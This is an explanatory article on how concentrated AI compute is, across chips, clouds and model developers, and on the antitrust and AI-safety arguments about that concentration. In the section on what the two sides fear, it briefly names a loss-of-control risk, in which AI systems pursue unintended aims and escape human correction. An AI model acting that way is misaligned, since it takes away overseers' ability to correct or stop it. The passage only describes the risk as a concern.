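# Concentration of AI compute as a concern of both antitrust and AI safety research

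## What do compute, concentration and market power mean in AI?

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence models, and by extension the chips and data centres that supply it. A model is a mathematical system with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by running enormous amounts of data through the model, and inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Both need a great deal of compute, and much of the recent progress in AI came from using more of it. A cloud company told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US antitrust agencies, that the quality of results was "mostly constrained by the amount of AI training computing resources" available, according to the FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

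A few companies make or own most of this compute. Competition authorities and critics of the large technology companies see this as a problem of economic and political power. AI safety researchers, who try to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, are more divided, because a concentrated supply may be dangerous but also gives governments fewer companies to monitor. The arguments between and within these groups depend on who sells what to whom, and on some terms from competition economics that people outside the field often confuse.

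### From chipmaking machines to applications

The industry calls the layers of inputs behind an AI product the AI "stack". A firm is upstream of the customers it supplies and downstream of its own suppliers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes the physical layers in detail in *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, a background paper for a December 2025 meeting of its members' competition officials.

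ASML, a Dutch company near the upstream end of the supply chain, builds lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Making the latest chips requires its extreme ultraviolet machines. Nikon and Canon also make lithography equipment, but neither has brought a working equivalent to market.

ASML sells to foundries, which manufacture chips to other companies' designs. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) leads this business, with Samsung and Intel well behind. The processor also needs fast memory, which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A packaging step joins the two into a working AI chip.

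Most companies that design AI chips do not own the factories that make them. Nvidia designs its chips, pays TSMC to make them and then sells them, as does AMD, its closest rival. Their main AI product is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which performs many calculations in parallel and so suits AI computation far better than an ordinary processor does. Nvidia also supplies CUDA, a software platform that works only with Nvidia chips, so a developer who has built on CUDA must rework its software as well as buy new hardware to switch to AMD. Amazon, Google and Microsoft design their own AI chips. For years outsiders could use these only by renting time on them, though the OECD notes reports that Google was looking to supply its chips to other cloud companies.

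Data centres come next. They house the chips in racks and provide networking, cooling and electricity. They use so much electricity that the industry often gives their size in megawatts. The very large owners are called hyperscalers. These are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, though some writers, including the OECD, use the word only for Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Cloud computing is the business of renting out this capacity on demand. Smaller companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius also rent out AI compute, and some do little else.

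The tenants include model developers. Those that train models at or near the current best level, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are called frontier developers. Their compute bills are very large. OpenAI's 2025 cloud deal with Oracle alone was worth $300 billion. Developers combine compute with training data and skilled staff to build models. Some sell access to their models, while others publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and, with enough compute, run.

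Applications are at the downstream end. They include chatbots, coding tools and the AI answers in a search engine, and they are the only layer most people see.

### Putting a number on concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market or an input. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares:

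HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring the market shares gives large firms extra weight. The index is close to zero in a market of many tiny firms and reaches 10,000 with a single seller.

If four firms share a market equally, each has 25%, and the HHI is four times 25 squared, or 2,500. If one firm has 90%, its share alone contributes 8,100. A single rival with the other 10% would add 100, and many very small rivals would add almost nothing, so the HHI must lie between 8,100 and 8,200. This narrow range is useful for AI, where figures for the smaller suppliers are often missing. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an economist's attempt to put the whole stack on one HHI scale, Akimitsu (2026) leaves out the squared shares of unnamed small suppliers for this reason and reports the result as a lower bound. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same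 score, which is four in the first market and about 1.2 in the second.

The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the merger guidelines that the department and the FTC issued jointly in 2023, classifies a market as "highly concentrated" if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. A market split equally among five firms has an index of 2,000, and one split equally among six has an index of 1,667. If a merger leaves a market above 1,800 and raises the index by more than 100 points, the agencies presume that it breaks the law, though the companies may try to prove otherwise. When firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by (*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*², or 2*ab*, so a firm with 20% of the market that buys one with 5% adds 200 points. The agencies also presume harm when the merged firm would have more than 30% of the market and the index rises by more than 100 points.

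The 1,800 mark is a convention. US agencies used it from 1982, raised it to 2,500 in 2010 and returned to 1,800 in 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Fortes (2025) reported in *US FTC, DOJ will continue to use 2023 merger guidelines in investigations* that both agencies kept the 2023 guidelines after the change of administration. The mark is a test for mergers, though it is often quoted as if it applied more widely. A company that reaches a 90% market share by outselling its competitors doesn't break any rule merely by having that share.

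Any HHI also depends on how the analyst defines the market. Nvidia's share of AI chips, for example, is smaller if the count includes the chips that Google designs and uses itself. The OECD similarly cautions about its own list of dominant suppliers, because it compiled the shares without the formal process that a competition authority uses to define a market.

### Why a concentrated market need not be a captive one

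Market power is a firm's ability to raise prices, worsen its terms or shut out rivals without losing its customers. Competition law focuses mostly on this power, which the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) does not measure.

A firm may hold a large share because its product is better or cheaper, so concentration can result from successful competition. Akimitsu collects warnings from several economists against inferring market power directly from market shares. They argue that it matters why concentration rose, and that finding out requires a study of the particular market. In fast-moving industries, firms may also compete *for* a market, each spending heavily to become its main supplier for some years. The winner's profits are then partly the reward that attracted the investment. The OECD is willing to view the high profits of AI hardware this way, "at least initially".

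A concentrated market does not always give its leading firms much market power, and AI models are a good example. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 OECD policy brief, describes the market for models as highly oligopolistic, meaning that a few firms dominate it. Yet the number of developers offering the best available quality at some given price rose from two to eight in three years, and a developer typically held such a position for only a few months. Prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Firms with secure market power do not usually behave like this. However, the price figures are weaker evidence than they look. Costs may have fallen too, so prices alone do not show how far above cost sellers could charge. The brief also points out that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, use far more computation per task, so a customer's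 bill can rise while the unit price drops.

The evidence leans the other way for chips. According to the OECD, Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells, is above 70%. Authorities treat sustained high profits as one sign of market power, but a high margin can come from good engineering as well as from a protected position. Telling the two apart requires asking what would happen if Nvidia treated its customers badly, which depends on barriers to entry and switching costs. A new chipmaker would face huge capital costs and long lead times, and Nvidia's customers have years of work invested in CUDA. Barriers like these turn a large market share into lasting power. Switching costs can also give a firm some power over existing customers in a market with a modest HHI. A business whose data and software sit in one company's cloud may find it expensive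 to leave, however many other clouds there are.

### Integration and foreclosure

Vertical integration means that one firm operates at several layers of the stack. Google is the most complete example. It designs chips, owns data centres and undersea cables, runs a cloud business, trains the Gemini models and uses them in its search engine.

Economists do not regard vertical integration as bad in itself, partly because it can avoid a problem called double marginalisation. Suppose a product costs $20 to make, nobody would pay $100 for it, and each dollar off the price brings in one more buyer. A single monopolist that makes and sells the product earns the most by charging $60, at which 40 people buy. If the business is split between a monopoly manufacturer and a monopoly retailer, the manufacturer does best to charge the retailer $60. The retailer then adds its own margin, raising the price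 to $80, and only 20 people buy. Merging the two monopolies would help customers by bringing the price back to $60. Integration can also make it easier to plan investment across layers, and it may bring a strong new competitor into a layer that nobody else can afford to enter, as when cloud companies design chips to reduce their dependence on Nvidia.

The danger is foreclosure, the use of control over an input or a sales channel to deny it to rivals. A company that both rents out compute and sells its own models could refuse capacity to a competing developer, supply it late, or charge more for it. It could also bundle its own model with the cloud service at a price that an independent developer cannot match. Turning away a paying customer costs money, so a firm needs a motive as well as the means. The OECD identifies one: the firm accepts a loss now to face fewer competitors later. Shortages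 make foreclosure easier to do and harder to prove, because a supplier that cannot serve everybody has to give some customers lower priority. The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2026) records participants' view that access to compute had become "a central lever of competitive advantage" for the firms that depend on it.

### The tools of competition policy

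Authorities have four main instruments, and the OECD goes through how each might apply to AI hardware and clouds.

Merger review lets an authority examine a deal and block it or attach conditions. Nvidia's $40 billion bid for Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's competitors license, collapsed in 2022 after regulators in several jurisdictions warned that the deal could restrict those competitors' access to the designs.

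Abuse of dominance cases (called monopolisation cases in the US) concern a powerful firm's conduct, such as tying one product to another or paying customers to avoid a rival. The authority has to define the market and show that the firm dominates it and that its conduct was abusive. This can take many years. The European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 over rebates to computer makers, and the EU's highest court finally ruled against the Commission on the rebates in 2024.

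Market studies let an authority investigate a whole sector without accusing anyone. In many countries they can lead only to recommendations, but some authorities can impose remedies afterwards without finding that any firm broke the law.

With rules set in advance, a competition authority doesn't have to prove an abuse each time. The EU's Digital Markets Act places standing duties on "gatekeepers", firms that other businesses depend on to reach their customers. Lawmakers designed it and similar laws for online platforms, so these laws only partly cover cloud services and hardly cover chips.

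### What the two sides fear

Competition critics, the scholars, campaigners and officials who treat the power of large technology companies as the main problem, want to use these tools on AI. They fear domination by the companies that already control search, online retail or business software, which would decide who may build AI and on what terms, and take most of the gains. The economist Luigi Zingales, whom Akimitsu cites, provides a theory for the political part of this fear. He argued that a firm with market power can afford to buy political influence and has good reason to want it, since it can use that influence to protect its market.

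Safety researchers start from the harm that AI itself could do. Some worry about catastrophic misuse, such as a terrorist group building a biological weapon with a model's help. Others worry about loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims that nobody intended and people can no longer correct or stop them. Another fear is that a small group, perhaps the leaders of a company or a government, could use advanced AI to seize power. All of these dangers could arise even in a perfectly competitive market, where nobody could overcharge for chips.

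Some people belong to both camps without contradiction. A seizure of power would be both a concentration of power and a catastrophe, so anyone who fears one has reason to care about who owns the data centres as well as what the models inside them can do.

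## How concentrated is AI compute, and will it stay so?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips, data centres and models, estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Yet the cloud market, where all of them except Meta rent out computing power, falls below the level at which US agencies call a market highly concentrated. Both findings can be right, because the first is about who owns AI compute and the second is about the market for renting computing power.

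### Who owns the chips

AI chips vary so much in computing power that a simple count would be misleading. Epoch AI therefore converts every chip into a number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used model. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations (a fast, low-precision kind of arithmetic) that a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit leaves out memory, data transfer speed and software quality, which also affect how much work a chip gets done. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the limiting factor.

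Chip companies rarely disclose who bought what. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how to estimate this by dividing each chipmaker's total sales among the likely buyers. Nvidia has told investors several times that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and analysts have estimated how that half splits. Epoch AI then compares the split with what each company spends on buildings and equipment. For 2025 it made a sensible but subjective adjustment, raising Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales from about 11% to about 13%, because the lower number implied that Meta was spending a shrinking part of its budget on Nvidia chips during an AI building boom. Another summary by Epoch AI gives the five hyperscalers about two-thirds of the world's compute, up from about 60%, so the rise of several points is better established than the exact level.

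Google is well ahead of the others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that it owns roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, or about 5 million H100-equivalents, almost 4 million of which come from its own TPU chips. Chinese companies together own just over 5%, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers, and their share has been falling. That share excludes smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad. Counting smuggled chips is unlikely to change it much. Epoch AI cites an estimate that over 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in 2024, and 100,000 H100s would be 0.5% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025.

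These shares put limits on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) for ownership. Google's 25% contributes 625 points. The other four hyperscalers hold 46% together, which adds about 530 points if they are equal in size and at most about 1,070 if none is larger than Google. Smaller owners add little, so the index is between roughly 1,150 and 1,700, below the US threshold of 1,800. Five firms can own most of an input without the HHI reaching that threshold, as long as one or two of them don't dominate the rest.

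### Who rents and who uses them

AI compute can be counted by who owns the chips or by who uses them. If Oracle buys a chip from Nvidia and rents it to OpenAI, Epoch AI's ownership data list the chip under Oracle, and the rent becomes part of Oracle's cloud revenue. Data on use list the same chip under OpenAI, which barely appears in the ownership data because it owns very little hardware.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's Superintelligence Labs 1 million and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These figures are highly uncertain. DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among its AI lab, cloud customers and other products.

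The estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Their share of the world's compute depends on how many chips were running, since new ones take weeks or months to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation if installation lags sales by one quarter, and about 12 million if it lags by two. The five developers' share would be 38% in the first case and 51% in the second. The article was published before the more detailed estimates and concluded that the five probably had less than half. Much of the rest probably goes to smaller developers, open-weight models, and the recommender systems that choose posts and ads on platforms like Instagram.

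Akimitsu gives cloud infrastructure an HHI of 1,410, based on revenue shares from Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Amazon received 29% of what businesses spent on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%, and the squares of those three numbers add up to exactly 1,410. This spending includes ordinary storage and web hosting as well as AI. It excludes the chips that companies keep for their own use, so Meta, which owns roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute but has no cloud business, has no share.

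Neither number measures concentration in the market frontier developers face. A developer that needs several hundred thousand AI chips has fewer possible suppliers than a retailer that needs web hosting, and it can't rent capacity that Google or Meta has reserved for its own products. An index of that narrower market could well be higher than 1,410, so the broad cloud figure is weak evidence that AI developers have plenty of choice.

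### Chips, memory and machines

Concentration rises steeply further up the supply chain. The table's last column gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index.

| Layer | Leading share, as reported by Akimitsu | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (largest provider) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
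| Chip-design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest supplier) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |

The figure for models is the least reliable. Akimitsu calls it a proxy. It is based on one day's traffic (20 July 2026) on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, so it excludes people who use ChatGPT directly. Chinese developers had about 66% of that traffic, yet Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the six leading Chinese AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. An index based on revenue would surely be much higher than 1,150. Akimitsu also computes an index from the number of frontier models each developer released. It is only about 490, but it gives a model with a billion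 users the same weight as one with hardly any.

Akimitsu's table gives no index for AI chips, the layer that matters most to developers, only a leading share of about 86%. That share alone contributes nearly 7,400 points. Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, attributes over 60% of the world's AI computing power to Nvidia and much of the rest to Google and Amazon. That count includes the chips Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. Even so, a 60% share alone contributes 3,600 points, twice the US threshold.

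Akimitsu concludes that the debate about competition in AI has focused on the wrong layers of the stack, and that the most concentrated layers are under foreign or state control, outside the jurisdiction of merger review. That is true of ASML's lithography machines and of gallium, a metal used in chips, about 99% of which is produced in China. But Nvidia is an American company, well within the jurisdiction of the US agencies, so the case for antitrust remains at the layer just above the cloud.

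How much a concentrated input can raise costs depends on its share of the total. If an input accounts for a fraction *θ* of what a product costs to make, a small rise in the input's price raises the cost of the product by *θ* times as much:

∂ln *C* / ∂ln *p* = *θ*

Here *C* is the unit cost of the product and *p* is the price of the input. Gallium makes up a negligible part of a chip's cost, so even a large rise in its price would barely affect that cost, but a complete cut-off could stop production. Servers, by contrast, account for about 60% of the cost of owning a large AI data centre, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Akimitsu cites, so a 10% rise in server prices would add about 6% to the total. Whoever controls the supply of AI chips can therefore affect developers through the price as well as by withholding chips.

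### Why size pays at the frontier

Whether the market will become more concentrated depends on costs. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) gives the fullest economic account of them. Training a large model is a fixed cost, which stays the same however many people later use the model. Adapting the model to a particular task or answering a single request costs much less. The average cost therefore falls as the number of users grows, an effect called economies of scale.

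Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a training run. Spread over 100 million users, the run costs $10 each. A rival that spends the same but attracts only 5 million users has to recover $200 from each. If answering requests costs both developers another $30 per user, the larger one breaks even at $40 per user and the rival at $230. Even with equally good engineers, the rival could be unable to match the larger developer's price.

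Actual spending follows a similar pattern. Press reports put OpenAI's 2025 cloud compute bill at $16 billion, and according to Epoch AI, the company split its compute about evenly between research and training and serving its users, who number around a billion. Research and training would then have cost roughly $8 per user. A competitor with the same research programme but 50 million users would spend $160 per user. The other half of the bill reduces this advantage of size, because the cost of answering requests rises with use. An AI company with twice the customers needs far more chips to serve them, whereas an ordinary software company can make extra copies almost for free.

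Developers also benefit from economies of scope, because one general model can edit text, check computer code and give health advice, so they can spread a single training cost across several industries. The firms that moved first have also secured chips, data and skilled staff. Korinek and Vipra point out that these advantages reinforce each other, since researchers prefer to work where there is enough compute for ambitious projects, and a newcomer has to pay extra to hire them.

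Together, these forces could create a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, an earlier version of the work, Vipra and Korinek (2023) found that the market for the most capable models tends strongly toward natural monopoly, and they expected intense competition among less capable models. They noted that a single producer would be efficient if only production costs mattered, because several firms training similar models duplicate one another's spending. But that producer would have great market power.

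Events over the next year counted against the prediction about the frontier. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead when the 2023 paper appeared. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that scored above the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking, and xAI, now part of SpaceX, had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. This made Korinek and Vipra more cautious. They argued that rising training costs reduce the number of developers a market of a given size can support, but that the market is growing too, and they could not tell whether costs or the market would grow faster.

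The number of frontier developers the market can support depends on whether sales keep pace with the cost of staying at the frontier. If customers pay $10 billion a year more than it costs to answer their requests, and staying at the frontier costs each developer $1 billion a year, the market can support at most ten developers. If the cost of staying at the frontier rises to $5 billion, there is room for two. If the $10 billion surplus also grows fivefold, there is room for ten again. So far, sales have grown quickly enough to keep several frontier developers in business. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, while OpenAI planned to triple its spending on compute over the full year. The market now looks like an oligopoly with large fixed costs, though it could still become a natural monopoly.

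Two of the forces that made earlier internet companies dominant are weaker in AI. A social network becomes more useful as more people join, but someone who uses ChatGPT gains little directly from other people using it. User data helps improve a model, but if the benefit of extra data falls off quickly, a lagging firm may gain more from it than the leader does.

Korinek and Vipra also describe a feedback loop that those internet companies lacked. AI models help write the code for the next generation of models, so a developer with better models may improve faster and extend its lead. In 2024 they cited Google's statement that AI produced over a quarter of its new code. By October 2026, Epoch AI was reporting that OpenAI researchers' use of AI coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. Heavy use of such tools doesn't prove that research has sped up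 in proportion, and competitors have them too. But if the feedback becomes strong enough, a small lead could turn into a monopoly much faster than economies of scale alone would allow.

Google is vertically integrated, so it can train models on its own chips and put them into Gmail, while independent developers have to make long-term deals with the owners of compute. Korinek and Vipra worried that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could use that position to stifle OpenAI once Microsoft had its own models. OpenAI has since signed up Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon too, which makes that danger much smaller.

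### Will the concentration erode?

The most obvious reason to expect AI compute to become less concentrated is that AI is getting cheaper. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. Small models have also become much better. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, for example, performs comparably to xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, according to Stanford HAI. But the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Very few companies can afford the newest abilities, though many more can soon afterwards. Vipra and Korinek expected roughly this division in 2023, but the leading group turned out to be larger than they expected.

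Open-weight models add to the pressure on prices, since their users pay only for compute. They do far less to spread ownership of compute, because those users still need chips, and the hyperscalers' clouds offer open-weight models alongside OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Even if everyone used free models, most of the payments could still go to five companies that rent out compute.

Custom chips reduce dependence on Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter and about half of Google's TPU stock at the end of 2025. If Google keeps most of them, the chip market will become less concentrated, but ownership of compute will become more concentrated. Broadcom also planned to sell TPUs directly to Anthropic, which would shift ownership of compute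 away from the hyperscalers. Neither outcome would reduce concentration in chip manufacturing, where, as Stanford HAI notes, one Taiwanese foundry makes most of the chips in US AI data centres.

New cloud companies are the clearest recent evidence that concentration is eroding. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy Research Group's figures for cloud infrastructure revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon had 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, SpaceX 3%, and Anthropic and CoreWeave 2% each. The index for the three leaders, calculated the same way as Akimitsu's 1,410, falls to 1,293. Much of that drop came from Amazon losing three percentage points while Google gained three, which made the leaders more equal. Their joint share fell by only a point or two, in a market that grew 55% in a year. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, expects many of the newcomers to struggle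 to make a profit and some of them to merge.

Nvidia's own statements also support this. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, its five largest customers still brought in slightly over half of its data-centre revenue, but other customers led the growth. This suggests that the hyperscalers' share of new Nvidia chips had stopped rising, at least for one quarter. Their share of all AI compute has not necessarily fallen, since Google and Amazon add large numbers of their own chips, and Epoch AI's data on ownership shares stop at the end of 2025.

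The number of rival model makers is the best argument against a natural monopoly, and the OECD has also counted a rising number of developers that offer the best quality at some price. But the rivals are not growing at the same pace. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and Anthropic's was probably growing even faster, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if the two companies together started with 20% of the world's compute and kept quadrupling it each year while the total kept tripling, their share would grow by a third each year and reach 80% within five years.

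Epoch AI's latest figures, published in November 2026, would shorten that timetable. They show that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the two developers still quadrupled theirs annually, they would go from 20% to 80% of the total in a little over three years. Epoch AI offers its scenario as an illustration, and it may well not come true. For the two developers to keep quadrupling after reaching 80%, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year from around $1 trillion, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Long before the two reached 80%, smaller developers could be bidding for a shrinking remainder of the world's compute, even if no hyperscaler had bought a larger share of the chips.

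## What harm do critics say control over compute, cloud and data does?

Critics argue that smaller developers, which have to bid for compute against much richer companies, come to depend on whoever owns the chips and data centres. In their view, this dependence gives the owners money, information about their customers and influence over the kind of AI that others build, and the owners' economic power eventually becomes political power. The evidence is strongest for the dependence. Critics base their claims about political effects mostly on how large companies have behaved in other industries.

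### Dependence on the owners of compute

Vipra and West (2023) set out an early version of the argument in *Computational Power and AI*, written for the AI Now Institute, an American research group that wants governments to curb the large technology companies. They wrote during a severe shortage of AI chips. Building its own data centres was far too expensive for a new developer, so it could either sign a contract with a large cloud company or build on a model from a company such as OpenAI, which itself ran on Microsoft's cloud. Vipra and West cite the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz's report that AI companies were spending more than 80% of their capital on compute. They also cite Google's claim that 70% of generative AI start-ups used its cloud, though they advise readers not to take that number too seriously.

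OpenAI is Vipra and West's most telling example of dependence on compute. It began as a nonprofit, and they attribute its change to a for-profit partnership to its need for compute and its lack of cash after Elon Musk left. Even after Microsoft invested $10 billion, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that the company was so short of GPUs that it would prefer fewer people to use its product.

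The same history also supports a more favorable view of the large companies. Microsoft's money paid for models that OpenAI could hardly have trained without it, and OpenAI is a new competitor even with a rich backer. It also no longer depends on Microsoft alone. The chip shortage helped some small cloud companies. According to observers cited by Vipra and West, Nvidia gave generous allocations of its best chips to firms like CoreWeave, in which it had invested, and held back supplies from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which were designing their own chips. That made the cloud market more competitive, but it also gave Nvidia a large say in who could compete.

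Critics say that customers can remain dependent on cloud companies even after a shortage of computing power ends. Two American law professors, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), describe a "cloud paradox" in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. A start-up rents computing power because it can't afford a data centre. Once it has grown, owning one might be cheaper, but the cost of switching, including fees for moving its data out, keeps it renting. Narechania and Sitaraman cite a 2021 Andreessen Horowitz estimate that the 50 largest public software companies could add about $100 billion to their market value by running their own computers. The estimate concerns ordinary software, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in companies that pay cloud bills, but it does suggest that switching costs were already high before the AI boom. The Nation (2025) also complains that cloud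 companies charge customers different prices for the same service and keep their pricing opaque.

### Money, information and direction

Economists call income a rent when it comes from owning something scarce and exceeds what the owner would need to keep supplying it. Jacobin's *The Cloud Cartel Has Created a Global Rentier Economy* (2026) presents Cecilia Rikap's argument that Amazon, Google and Microsoft now collect "intellectual rents" from other firms around the world. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, a chapter of its 2025 report *Artificial Power*, explains that cloud companies are well placed to do this because whichever developer has the best model needs more compute to train the next one and to answer its users, and usually rents it from one of these companies.

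However, a large cloud bill for OpenAI doesn't necessarily mean large rents for its suppliers, because much of the money must go on chips, buildings and electricity, which any supplier would have to pay for. Profit margins are better evidence of rents. Narechania and Sitaraman put Amazon's cloud margin at around 30%, less than half of Nvidia's gross margin. The two margins deduct different costs, but they suggest that chips are a more likely source of large rents than the cloud.

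In *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute argues that the large technology companies gain from the data-centre boom even if the AI boom fails. It is hard to believe that all of them would. Oracle, for example, could be left with many idle chips if OpenAI couldn't pay for the capacity it has ordered. The report also claimed that AI had no profitable uses and none in prospect. Anthropic's rapid revenue growth since then is evidence against this. Revenue isn't profit, but businesses evidently consider some uses of AI worth paying for.

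Cloud companies can also see which of their customers' products sell and offer their own versions. In 2019 Amazon launched DocumentDB, a database service based on the open-source database MongoDB. Narechania and Sitaraman report similar complaints from several other firms, and fear that investors will avoid any product that a dominant cloud company might copy. They cite economists who have modelled such a "kill zone" around large platforms. This is still largely a prediction for AI, since the documented cases come from ordinary software, and MongoDB was easy to imitate without inside information because it was open source. But a company that sells access to a model and also sells applications built on it has the same opportunity. It could give its own applications lower prices or earlier access to a new version of the model.

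Narechania and Sitaraman concede that integration may have technical benefits, since a chip designed for one task may work best in a cloud built around it. They compare this with the old dispute over whether cable companies should open their networks to rival internet providers, in which the companies argued that they had to control the equipment to provide good service. Such claims can be true, but a regulator will struggle to separate the technical argument from the company's commercial interest in making it.

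The owners' influence over the direction of research is harder to document. Vipra and West draw on the "hardware lottery", AI researcher Sara Hooker's observation that ideas often succeed because they suit the available machines. Researchers long neglected neural networks, the basis of today's models, partly because the hardware of the time could not run them well. Vipra and West add that companies that have already paid for enormous data centres have a commercial motive to keep AI dependent on them. That may be so, but larger models also performed better, as Vipra and West acknowledge, so developers would have had reason to build them whoever owned the hardware.

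Universities have lost ground. Vipra and West report that the largest academic model of recent years used 1% of the compute behind the largest industrial one. *Open science falling behind in the era of artificial intelligence* cites Stanford's 2025 count of notable models, which found 55 from industry and none from academia. It also reports that new American AI PhDs split about evenly between industry and academia in 2011, but by 2022 71% went to industry and 20% to academia. Marciniak (2026) regards this as a threat to the freedom of science in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, an article on human rights in the EU. Academics are free to publish, but without enough compute they can't reproduce or test what companies claim about frontier models.

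### Data and users that rivals cannot buy

Anyone with enough money can buy compute, but some data is not for sale. A search company holds years of queries and has no obligation to sell them to a competitor. Narechania and Sitaraman think such an advantage could grow into an insurmountable lead in some fields. The first successful product attracts users, and its owner learns from their requests what people want and where the product fails. The owner then improves the product, which attracts more users and brings in more data.

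There is some evidence that companies guard their data. Narechania and Sitaraman note that in 2023 Microsoft threatened to cut off rival search engines that licensed its search data if they used the data for their own AI products. Websites such as Reddit, whose text developers had taken for free, began to demand payment, which hurts poor developers more than rich ones. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* reports that people who ask a chatbot a question are less likely to post it on a public website. The open web then gains less new text that any developer could use, while the chatbot's owner keeps the conversation.

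Large platforms also own the products through which people encounter AI. In January 2025, Google added its Gemini models to its office software for businesses and raised the software's price, which a developer without an office suite cannot do. AI Now uses this example to show how cloud companies lock in their customers.

Yet OpenAI and Anthropic became frontier developers without owning a search engine, a social network or an office suite, which suggests that platform data isn't indispensable. One possible explanation is Korinek and Vipra's point that extra user data may soon stop helping much. Private data probably matters more in narrower fields such as medical diagnosis, where the open web is a poor substitute for patient records. OpenAI also now has so many conversations of its own that the data argument applies to it as much as to Google.

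### What open models leave closed

Open-weight models are the usual answer to worries about concentration. *Language Models as a Challenge for Business Ethics* presents the argument that these models may counterbalance concentrated power because outsiders can inspect them for bias and adapt them to languages and uses that the large companies neglect.

David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker gave the best-known reply in *Open (For Business)*, which Narechania and Sitaraman quote and build on. They accept that a few very open AI systems exist, but building one from scratch, or running it for large numbers of people, takes resources that hardly anyone outside large companies has.

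Openness can also benefit the company that provides it. Meta released PyTorch, the software that most academic researchers use to build AI models, and can now easily adopt what those researchers produce with it. Its licence for the Llama 3.1 model requires anyone whose products have more than 700 million users to ask Meta's permission, so Meta can refuse it to its largest rivals.

Narechania and Sitaraman cite Linux as an open product that failed to displace Windows or Apple's systems. The cloud market illustrates their point better, because Linux became the standard operating system for cloud servers and three companies still came to dominate the market. Open-weight models could be just as successful without weakening the owners of compute.

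### Bias and privacy as market problems

Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that bias, intrusiveness and other harms usually debated as problems of product design result partly from market structure. They imagine cancer-diagnosis software whose owner has the only good set of patient data. Hospitals cannot go elsewhere, so the owner loses little by charging more and spending less on accuracy. In another example, a large AI company has driven out its competitors in facial recognition, and police forces that want a less biased system have nowhere to buy one. A flaw in a widely used model also spreads to every application built on it. If there were several good models, some customers would escape the flaw, and comparing the models might expose it.

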